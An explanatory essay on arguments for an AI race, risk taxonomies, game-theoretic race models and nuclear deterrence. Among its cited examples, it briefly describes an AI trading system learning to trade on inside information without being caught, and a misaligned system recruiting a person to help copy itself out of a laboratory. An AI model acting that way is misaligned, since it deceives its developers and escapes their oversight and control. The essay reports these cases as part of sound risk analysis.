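# Which AI Risks the Standard Arguments for Racing Actually Address

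## The arguments for racing and the kinds of risk

An AI race is a contest between countries or companies to reach some level of artificial intelligence before a rival does. Governments and AI developers often defend fast development by pointing to a rival, which for Americans is nearly always China. Critics answer that haste makes the technology itself more dangerous. The dispute is hard to follow partly because the two sides tend to have different harms in mind, and a lead over China may protect the United States from some of those harms but not from others.

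A clear example came in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports his warning that within six to twelve months AI might coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. The day after Amodei's call, President Donald Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins". Trump also told reporters that winning would help with the risks, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). Two days later, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium, saying "we will lose our edge to China", according to *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (Reuters, 2026).

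An American lead would help against some of the feared harms but not others. If a hostile government launched the swarms, stronger American defences would help, and the fear of American retaliation might too. If the swarms ran out of control from a laboratory in California, the damage would be the same whether the nearest Chinese laboratory was six months behind or level. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, was worried about a harm more like the second, in which developers build a mind "without understanding what it wants" (quoted in Superville and Tang). A shared harm is one that falls on everyone, whichever country or company built the AI. Washington was somewhat receptive to this idea, since in the same week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026).

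### What counts as racing

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing by its motive. An actor races when its decisions about frontier AI (the most capable models of the time) are driven mainly by the goal of speeding up its own work to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. A racer therefore avoids rules and voluntary limits that would slow its own development, and it tries to slow its competitors. Much talk of a race does not describe racing in this sense, and in 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think such a race had begun, although people were already using the rhetoric of one.

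They treat the loss of caution as a consequence of racing, and cite earlier work for this. A simpler definition includes the loss of caution and covers any capability that a rival might reach first, not only AGI. Racing then means choosing a faster pace of AI development mainly to be ahead of a rival, and accepting less caution as a result.

Much AI development is not racing in this sense. A hospital that trains a model to read scans is not racing, and neither is a company that builds a frontier model for profit and would hold it back for a year if the safety tests went badly. Staying competitive is closer to racing. A government may want AI progress because its economy competes with others, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a finish, and that there is no such thing as a GDP race. For them, the finish is a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large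 enough to let its holder dominate all others. If no such advantage is at stake, losing is much less frightening, because the losers can catch up and the winner cannot dominate them in the meantime.

That is too strict for some purposes. A defence ministry might cut short the testing of a cyberweapon to field it six months before a rival does. Even if it did not seek world domination, it would still be racing, because it would be trading caution for position. An actor that keeps up with its rivals without dropping any precaution it would otherwise have taken is competing but not racing, and most of the objections to racing do not apply to it.

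Pace also differs from lead. A lead is the time by which one developer or country reaches a given capability before its nearest rival, and either can lengthen its lead by going faster or by slowing the rival down. Amodei's proposal relied on the second method. It combined the slowdown with tighter controls on chip exports to China, as Qi noted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst whom Qi interviewed, saw the entire slowdown campaign as an attempt to stop Chinese firms from closing the gap. Whatever the motive, an argument that we should be ahead is not by itself an argument that we should go faster.

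### Four arguments for going faster

According to the deterrence argument, we must keep up in AI so that a rival expects to lose by attacking or coercing us. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) quotes a similar argument from Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Work thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it found itself at a disadvantage "because they're operating at machine speed". This is a case for matching a rival who has already moved, which is much weaker than a case for being first.

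According to the preemption argument, we must build the most powerful AI first because a hostile actor would use it to dominate us. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put it in its starkest form in 2024, in a set of essays that reportedly found readers in US policy circles: in the race to AGI, "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who quote the line, find the same thought in an official body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 advised Congress to fund a programme on the model of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. (Preemption in this sense means building first. Striking a rival's project to stop it is a preventive attack.)

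The norm-shaping argument is that whoever leads in AI sets the rules, standards and values under which people build and use it, so we should lead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has similarly argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do.

The defensive-advantage argument is that defenders need the strongest AI before attackers have it. An early version appears in *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns*, a forum post by simeon_c (2023) that does not endorse it. In the post's scenario, weak AGIs in many hands might make bioweapons or massive cyberattacks possible before anyone has a "defensive AGI" able to stop them, so a laboratory that trusted itself would want to get through that period quickly. Part of this argument has firm support inside the industry. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a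 Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), favours using AI to patch vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure before attackers exploit them. The paper does not conclude that developers should race, and it warns of a race to the bottom on safety.

These arguments require different positions relative to rivals, so a country's lead could be large enough for one purpose and far too small for another. Deterrence requires rough parity with another state. Preemption requires getting there before a particular enemy, by a margin wide enough to matter. To shape norms, a country must stay ahead long enough for others to adopt its rules. For a defensive advantage, it must be ahead of attackers, who may be criminals with no AI programme of their own.

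### Five kinds of risk

Misuse is people deliberately using AI to do harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological attack. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how easily a helpful system can be made harmful. In 2022, researchers took an AI that designed drugs and changed its objective to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX.

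Adversary aggression is a hostile state using AI to attack, coerce or dominate others. For instance, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss how AI-based intelligence might let a state locate its opponent's missiles and submarines and strike them with less fear of nuclear retaliation.

An accident is harm that nobody intended, caused by error, haste or failure in an AI system or its operators. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and causes an outage because it had no information that the line needed maintenance.

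Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Suppose a developer trains a system to trade shares, rewarding it for profit and penalising it whenever the developer catches it trading on inside information. Shah and colleagues observe that these incentives favour undetected insider trading, so the system may learn to trade on inside information without getting caught.

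Emergent interaction is harm that arises when many AI systems, firms or states act on one another, even if no single one is at fault. For example, firms and ministries might each keep handing a few more decisions to AI systems because their competitors do. Even if every system works as its owner intended, society's institutions could eventually stop responding to its people.

In the late 2010s, people commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels focus attention on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. As a counterexample, they gave the railways of 1914. In one account of how the First World War began, which historians still dispute, interlocking train timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. No one misused the trains, and they ran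 as they should. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called such risks structural, by which they meant that changing any one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk much the same.

Six years later Shah and colleagues kept misuse and structural risk but divided accidents into misalignment and mistakes. They sort risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because that determines the defence. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, while mistakes have no adversary and happen because the world is complicated. They then set aside mistakes and structural risks. They think ordinary safety engineering can make severe harm from mistakes very unlikely, while structural risks often call for new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address.

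Neither scheme has a separate category for adversary aggression, the harm that people who argue for racing most often name. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent, which excludes a state that builds a model to attack its neighbour and uses it to do so. Misuse in the everyday sense would include that state, but it would also put states and small groups in one category, and a lead affects them differently. A government has territory and a future to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people, wanted to bring about the end of the world. It is hard to see how another country's lead in technology would have mattered to the cult.

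The classifications correspond only roughly:

| Kind of risk | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use |
| Adversary aggression | Partly misuse, partly structure | No separate place | Partly malicious use, partly AI race |
| Accident | Accident | Mistakes | Organizational risks |
| Misalignment | Accident | Misalignment | Rogue AIs |
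| Emergent interaction | Structure | Structural risks | AI race |

Hendrycks and colleagues count the AI race as one of four sources of catastrophe. They have a point, since competitive pressure can push everyone into unsafe choices that no one wanted. But if racing is a risk by definition, we can't ask whether it reduces risk on balance, as people who favour racing believe it does. It seems fairer to treat racing as a choice and examine how it affects each kind of harm.

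The kinds of risk can overlap. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The crash was an accident, but competition was one of its causes. Shah and colleagues describe a different mixed case, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the laboratory. They say their risk areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and they would address a mixed case with the defences suited to each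 part. Claims about racing also need to be assessed for each part separately, because evidence that a lead would help against the malicious accomplice is not evidence that it would help against the misaligned system.

### Four questions to put to each argument

In an April 2023 post, simeon_c described how worries about misuse and accidents can lead to opposite conclusions about racing. If the leaders of an AI laboratory worry mostly about misuse and believe they are the most ethical of the people who might build AGI, it makes sense for them to race, because whoever controls AGI will have enormous power over everyone else. Someone who worries about accidents, which in the post include misalignment, and doubts that researchers can solve the problem quickly will think racing is about the worst thing the laboratory could do, because it leaves little time to understand what goes on inside the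 models and rewards the easiest patch that works. The two risks also differ, according to the post, because a developer can limit misuse by restricting who has access to a model, but those restrictions do not stop a system from going wrong by itself. In this account, people can disagree about racing without anyone lying or being power-hungry, because they hold different beliefs about which danger is larger.

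The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying under the post, disagreed with the stronger claim that racing is suicide. A developer might reason that catastrophe is far from certain, that some other developer would probably cause it anyway, and that its own extra speed therefore adds little risk. In Christiano's hypothetical, such a developer concludes that racing adds 0.03% to the risk of doom for every 1% it adds to the developer's share of the future. Anyone who believed those figures would not find the suicide argument compelling. Christiano's own objection was that no developer should unilaterally take even a 10% chance of an AI takeover, however large the benefit of winning. On this view, racing could be in a developer's interest and everyone else could still have good reason to oppose it.

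Reducing one risk can also feed another. In a companion paper, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), *Misalignment or misuse?*, the same two philosophers argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think that better techniques could in principle avoid this. So a claim that racing makes "AI risk" smaller is too coarse to assess. It has to name a harm, and then four questions apply:

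1. Does the harm depend on who leads?
2. By what steps would a lead reduce it?
3. Does speed itself increase it?
4. Could a slower course bring the same reduction?

The risk of world domination by a hostile government depends on who leads the race, but the risk from the overloaded power line does not, at least directly. Someone may reply that a careful leader would use its head start to make systems safer, but that depends on several steps, any of which could fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the preemption argument: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. If any one of these is false, the argument loses most of its urgency.

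The question about speed is how much difference one actor's pace makes. It may make little difference if others would do the same damage anyway, as Christiano's imagined developer supposes. Speeding up may also greatly increase the risk. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a motive to attack before that happens, so a government that races to protect itself from aggression can provoke an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among five catastrophic risks from AI. A technical solution to alignment would eliminate only one of the five, takeover by misaligned AGI.

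simeon_c noted that the two camps need to disagree on little besides the pace of AI development. Several measures help against both misuse and accidents: audits, licences, keeping models closed, governing the supply of computing power, and making models harder to trick into breaking their rules.

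## What the game theory of a race says about shared risk

How fast a country should develop AI depends partly on what its rival will do, and the rival faces the same problem. Game theory studies such choices. A modeller lists the players, their options and a payoff, which is a number for how much a player values an outcome. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. People who talk about an AI race usually assume it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced than if both did. Whether AI development has that structure depends on how large the shared harm is and who adds to it.

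### A race between two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) presents about the simplest model that contains both a prize and a shared harm. Two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between proceeding carefully and accelerating, which takes resources away from limiting risk. Exactly one of them reaches AGI first.

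The country that arrives first receives a payoff A. The other receives B, which is lower but still positive, because it can adopt the technology later. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one accelerates, the careful country still has a chance x, below one half, of arriving first. If either country accelerates, both lose c from their payoffs.

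Suppose the rival is careful. Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, and winning is worth A − B more than losing, so the expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). Against that stands the cost c, which nobody would have paid otherwise. Accelerating therefore pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the rival accelerates, the country incurs c whatever it does. Accelerating too raises its chance of winning from x to 0.5, which is again worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but this time it adds no further loss. So in this model the country always does better by matching a rival that accelerates, even if c is enormous.

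If the inequality holds, racing is the better choice whether the rival races or is careful, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger than the gain, the game becomes a coordination game with two equilibria, one where both countries are careful and one where both race. In either equilibrium, neither country has a reason to change course alone.

Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. The gain from accelerating is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and the expected payoffs are these:

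| | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 6.6 for the accelerator, 3.4 for the careful country | 5.6 for the accelerator, 2.4 for the careful country |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 4 each |

With c = 1, a country facing a careful rival can get 6.6 instead of 6 by accelerating, so it accelerates. The rival reasons the same way, and both end up with 5. With c = 2, accelerating against a careful rival yields only 5.6, so mutual care becomes stable. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate too, because that yields 4 and being careful yields 2.4.

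How much trust mutual care requires depends on the size of the shared harm, c. Accelerating gains a country 1.6 whatever its rival does, and it adds the harm c only if the rival would have been careful. A country that thinks its rival will be careful with probability q should therefore hold back when q × c is more than 1.6. That means q must be above 80% when c = 2, 40% when c = 4, and 10% when c = 16. A bigger shared harm thus makes restraint easier to sustain, provided that governments believe in the harm and each thinks the other might hold back. Abraham and colleagues accordingly put much weight on ways for each side to verify what the other is doing.

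### What the shared cost contains

Abraham and colleagues include very different dangers in c: misuse of AI to create weapons of mass destruction, misaligned or out-of-control AI, and instability between great powers that could end in war. The fear of a hostile state with better AI is reflected instead in the gap between A and B, because domination by the winner is part of what would make second place bad.

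In this model, then, racing can help a country only with A − B and can never make c smaller. Someone who believes the defensive-advantage argument could fairly object that a leader might use its AI to protect people against misuse, so c should be lower when the right country wins. Someone who expects a careful leader to spend its head start on safety would raise the same objection. The model assumes that c is the same whoever wins, which rules out both claims from the start, so it can't count as evidence that racing does nothing about misuse or misalignment.

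The harm is the same even when the careful country beats an accelerating rival. That makes sense if the rival's rushed system is still dangerous when it arrives second, or if the race itself has brought the two countries close to war. It makes much less sense if the main danger is that the first AGI takes over, because here the careful country built the first one.

The second country also adds nothing to c by joining in, because one accelerating country already creates all of it. A country therefore always does better by matching a racer, and Christiano's imagined developer reasoned in much the same way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this kind of reasoning the "cancellation effect" in a more elaborate model where the players choose when to deploy, and concludes that racing is the only rational strategy even in the face of existential risk.

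### When a second racer makes things worse

Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one, which would change the game, but they do not work out how. The extension below is not theirs. It adds only one number, d, which is the additional loss each country suffers when both accelerate.

Against a careful rival, nothing changes. Against a racer, joining in still gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), but now it costs d, so racing against a racer pays only if

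(0.5 − x)(A − B) > d.

Keep A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3 and c = 1, and let d = 2. Two racing countries now get 3 each, while a country that stays careful against a racer gets 3.4. The best reply to a racer is not to race. With the gain from accelerating at 1.6, there are four possibilities:

| | d below 1.6 | d above 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| c below 1.6 | Race whatever the rival does (prisoner's dilemma) | Do the opposite of the rival (chicken) |
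| c above 1.6 | Do the same as the rival (coordination game) | Stay careful whatever the rival does |

Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Abraham and colleagues set it aside because their model produces it only under implausible assumptions, such as a careful country being more likely to win than a hasty one. With d in the model, Chicken requires only that the second racer adds enough danger. The game gives a country a motive to sound more committed to racing than it is. If it can convince its rival that it will race no matter what, the rival does best to hold back, and the committed country gets 6.6. If both try this and neither yields, they get 3 each, the worst result in the game.

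The size of d depends on the harm. Suppose that the only danger is the first AGI, that it is dangerous only if its maker hurried, and that a hurried AGI does each country an average harm of H. A hurried system comes first 70% of the time if one country accelerates, and always if both do. So c is 0.7H and d is 0.3H, and a country facing a racer does better by staying careful once H is above about 5.3, or two thirds of the gap between winning and losing. Its restraint preserves a 30% chance that the first AGI will be one whose makers took precautions. If that chance were only 10%, H would have to be above four times the gap for restraint to be the better choice, and if the country had no chance of winning, its restraint would not reduce the danger at all.

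The value of d would differ for other harms. If a single reckless project already made catastrophe nearly certain, a second could add almost no risk, and d would be close to zero. If the danger is war between two governments that each fear imminent defeat, or accidents inside each country's own military systems, the second racer might double the risk.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think the case is unrealistic. They argue that a rival's decision is not fixed, and that racing may persuade it that it has to race too. In the two-country models, neither side can influence the other this way, because both choose once and at the same time.

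### Earlier models: rivals, enmity and information

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) introduced the first formal model of an AI race and used it to study how much safety competing teams would give up. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

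If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each of n teams settles on a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two fully hostile teams and 80% for five. If the two teams are only half as hostile, the chance falls to zero, because winning is no longer worth any sacrifice of safety.

When the two hostile teams learn their own skill, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate, and a leading team cuts them when it sees a rival close behind. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that everyone would be better off without this information.

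There are exceptions. If teams know only their own skill, and skill matters much more than haste, then adding teams makes the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that skimped on safety. Making every team's skill public can also be safer than keeping it private when hostility is mild. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the formulas give a 42% chance of disaster if both teams know each other's skill and 56% if each knows only its own.

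In that model the best score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, made the outcome partly a matter of luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In their model, two states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while two that discover they are close may sacrifice safety to get ahead. Overall, public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge except in highly decisive races, so the earlier warning about information applies to fewer cases.

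Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Manhattan Project as an example. Some of its physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but the government preferred speed, partly because it was uncertain about German progress. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

They also looked at races in which the loser's precautions affect everyone's safety as well as the winner's. Such races are more dangerous because safety becomes a public good, so each state bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. This makes d less reassuring, since the danger added by a second racer restrains a country only to the extent that the country itself would suffer from it.

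Newer work supports the early finding about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of doom rises. Above a certain market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

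### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Critics of racing often accept that countries have conflicting interests and dispute which game they are in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the payoffs as a supporter of racing might see them and revise them step by step:

| | Neither races | Lone racer | Country left behind | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
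| After counting the dangers of haste | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They ask readers to attend to the order of the numbers, not their size. The dangers of haste alone leave the order in the second row the same as in the first, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but with a worse outcome. Doubt about domination matters more, because a country that races alone no longer does better than one in a mutual pause. Even so, racing is never the worse choice in the third row, and it is the better one if the rival races. Only the last step makes restraint the strictly better reply to restraint, and it rests on a judgement that cooperation is feasible and would reduce both the risks of AI and the risk of war.

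The final row is what Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call a trust dilemma: both sides prefer mutual restraint to everything else, but each will race if it expects the other to. This is the same structure as the RAND coordination game. Katzke and Futerman reach it by arguing that a race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) defeats its own purpose. Their payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for a lone racer and 0 for the country it leaves behind. (The mixed cells in their table make sense only if one reads the column player's payoff first.)

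They write that if there is a "non-negligible" chance that superintelligence would lead to war, loss of control or political upheaval at home, both the United States and China would prefer that nobody develop it. The RAND inequality shows that a non-negligible chance is not enough, because the harm has to exceed the advantage that racing brings. With c = 1, the shared harm is far from negligible, yet a country still gains by racing against a careful rival.

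Two sides can agree that they are in a trust dilemma and still not know how much trust they need. Taken literally, Katzke and Futerman's payoffs would make restraint worthwhile for a country that saw just over an 11% chance of its rival holding back. That threshold rises to a third in the last row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, and to 80% in the RAND example with c = 2. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. That is plainly right if the threshold is 11%, but if it is 80%, a few suspicious satellite images of a data centre might be enough to end the agreement.

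### Races that last for years

Countries revise their plans every year, and each can punish the other for speeding up, so Abraham and colleagues add repeated rounds to their model. In each round, AGI does not arrive with probability p, in which case both countries collect a return on their ordinary AI progress and play again. If c = 1 and each country keeps to the course it chooses, mutual care is stable when the ordinary return from care exceeds the return from accelerating alone by more than 0.6 × (1 − p)/p. The required margin per round is about 0.07 if p is 0.9 and 0.6 if p is 0.5.

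They also consider a "grim trigger", a strategy in which both countries start out careful and both accelerate for good as soon as either does. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, this threat keeps them careful as long as each does better per round when both are careful than when both accelerate. The same formulas imply that cooperation weakens as AGI gets close, because fewer rounds remain to benefit from cooperating or to punish cheating. Any threat also requires that countries be able to detect cheating.

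*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In the paper's model, stopping is irreversible, and when the risk is high each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. The outcome then depends on trust, the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational rather than a fanatic who will never stop. With low trust, both firms race until disaster strikes, while with moderate trust they may either do the same or stop at once.

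In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. The model assumes that safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' top speed. Danger arises only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but "pacing" (keeping level with safety) is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria. At high levels, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing for ever is not.

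Their intermediate case is close to the RAND coordination game. In one numerical example, a leader that slows down while its rival races gets 0.3396 relative to its initial profits, while racing immediately gets it 0.3448. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to rule out slowing down alone. When the risk is high, however, a leader gains by slowing briefly even if its rival never does. The leader's own technology sets the level of danger, so its pause makes everyone safer until the rival catches up, while a laggard's pause does not. If this is roughly how the danger works, the leading country is best placed to reduce the shared risk by itself.

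Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate risk, pacing survives only if that delay is short enough, and they suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten it. This is nearly the reverse of the 2013 advice about information, because ignorance helped teams already committed to a race, while firms trying to sustain a slowdown need to see each other's progress.

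### Where the payoffs come from

Nobody has measured A, B, c or d. In each of these models the authors choose the payoffs, or a range of them, and the conclusion follows from that choice. The choice of formula alone can almost guarantee a race. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. That formula has no term for a harm both countries would suffer and, unsurprisingly, each country then cuts alignment work to the minimum it can get away with. The paper's stated reason is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misalignment is a prospective one. Governments may think this way, but that is a claim about their psychology, and the formula is not evidence for it.

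*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with a model of two unequal states. Under some conditions both race, under others both pause, and in between they face a coordination game. In a fourth case, the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The outcome depends mainly on C, the harm from losing control of superintelligence relative to the value of winning safely. The model lets C exceed 1, since extinction could be worse than any strategic defeat, and when C is high enough, a moratorium serves each state's own interest.

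In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 15% from racing and zero from pausing. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, but those surveys covered bad outcomes from AI in general, not how much worse a race would make them. They cite open letters and opinion polls as evidence that states are coming to see C as higher, but these provide little evidence of how the leaders of the United States or China would weigh a chance of extinction against a chance of subjugation.

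That trade-off decides many cases. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it instead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that considers those outcomes equally bad will build, since 10% is less than 20%. But if a Chinese system would carry the same 10% risk of loss of control, holding back means a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. Building is then the better choice only for someone who thinks dominance is at least 44% as bad as extinction. Two officials could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about racing. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), an online essay, has sliders that let readers see how the result changes with their own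 estimate of the chance of doom.

Even with the right payoffs, these models would establish only what is in the players' interest. A third country would share in c but has no chance of winning A.

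## Deterrence: matching a rival so that it does not attack

In the models above, second place is bad partly because the winner might turn its AI against the loser. The deterrence argument about this danger has three steps. Better AI makes armed forces stronger, for example by finding targets faster, steering swarms of drones or breaking into enemy networks. A country that falls far enough behind can no longer defend itself, so a rival can take its territory or extract concessions by threatening to. If the country keeps up, the rival expects to lose more than it would gain by attacking, so it does not attack.

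All three steps concern a hostile government, so the argument directly addresses only the risk of adversary aggression. It also supports only rough parity, because once a rival expects to lose by attacking, extra speed adds little deterrence. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, went well beyond this when he ordered the military to build AI into a range of its systems. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote him as saying that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Trading caution for speed, as he describes, needs some argument beyond deterrence.

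Deterrence without a race is conceivable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry hard to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They present this as a strategy for neither winning nor slowing the race to AGI.

For countries with nuclear weapons, even the second step is doubtful. James Fearon, a political scientist, explains why in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has a tiny economy, 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's, yet neither country could safely invade it. A nuclear state is protected by its second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack.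 Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of escalation, so a weaker side that cares more about the outcome can still win. If that is right, a country could fall well behind in AI, and in the wealth and weapons that AI produces, without becoming vulnerable to conquest.

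The argument is stronger where nuclear weapons offer less protection, either because a country has none or because a nuclear state may not risk escalation over territory that matters little to it. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the opening stage of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that if both sides had AI, it would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground and expose themselves.

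### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Fearon's reassurance depends on the second strike surviving. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, two specialists in AI and national security interviewed by 80,000 Hours, describe three ways a country might eliminate a rival's second strike. It could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival fires back.

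Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might detect their faint traces by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes. A defender could respond by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so Winter-Levy argues that an attacker that missed even one submarine would probably not achieve any meaningful victory.

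Truck-mounted missile launchers look more exposed, because AI is good at tasks like spotting them in huge numbers of images. But hiding them can be cheap. Lalwani mentions nets over roads and decoy vehicles. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that an attacker who finds a launcher must still pass on its position and get a weapon there before the launcher drives away.

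Missile defence has to track objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in under half an hour. Winter-Levy cites a possible American programme that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb delivered another way. Fearon suggests that a worried state could smuggle small devices into its enemy's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs, and notes that Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

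Cyberattacks on command systems are the most uncertain of these routes. Fearon expects states to respond with stricter air gaps, which physically separate critical computers from outside networks, and with printed tables of random codes. Even disabling the commanders may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may order the crew to retaliate if they conclude that the country has been destroyed.

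Fearon objects more generally that nobody can rehearse such an attack. Thousands of steps have to work the first time, against an opponent who is trying to deceive the attacker, and no amount of intelligence can supply test data for an event that has never happened. Some choices are also unpredictable in practice. If a general picks a route by tossing a coin in private, an AI won't have enough information about the toss to predict the route before the order goes out.

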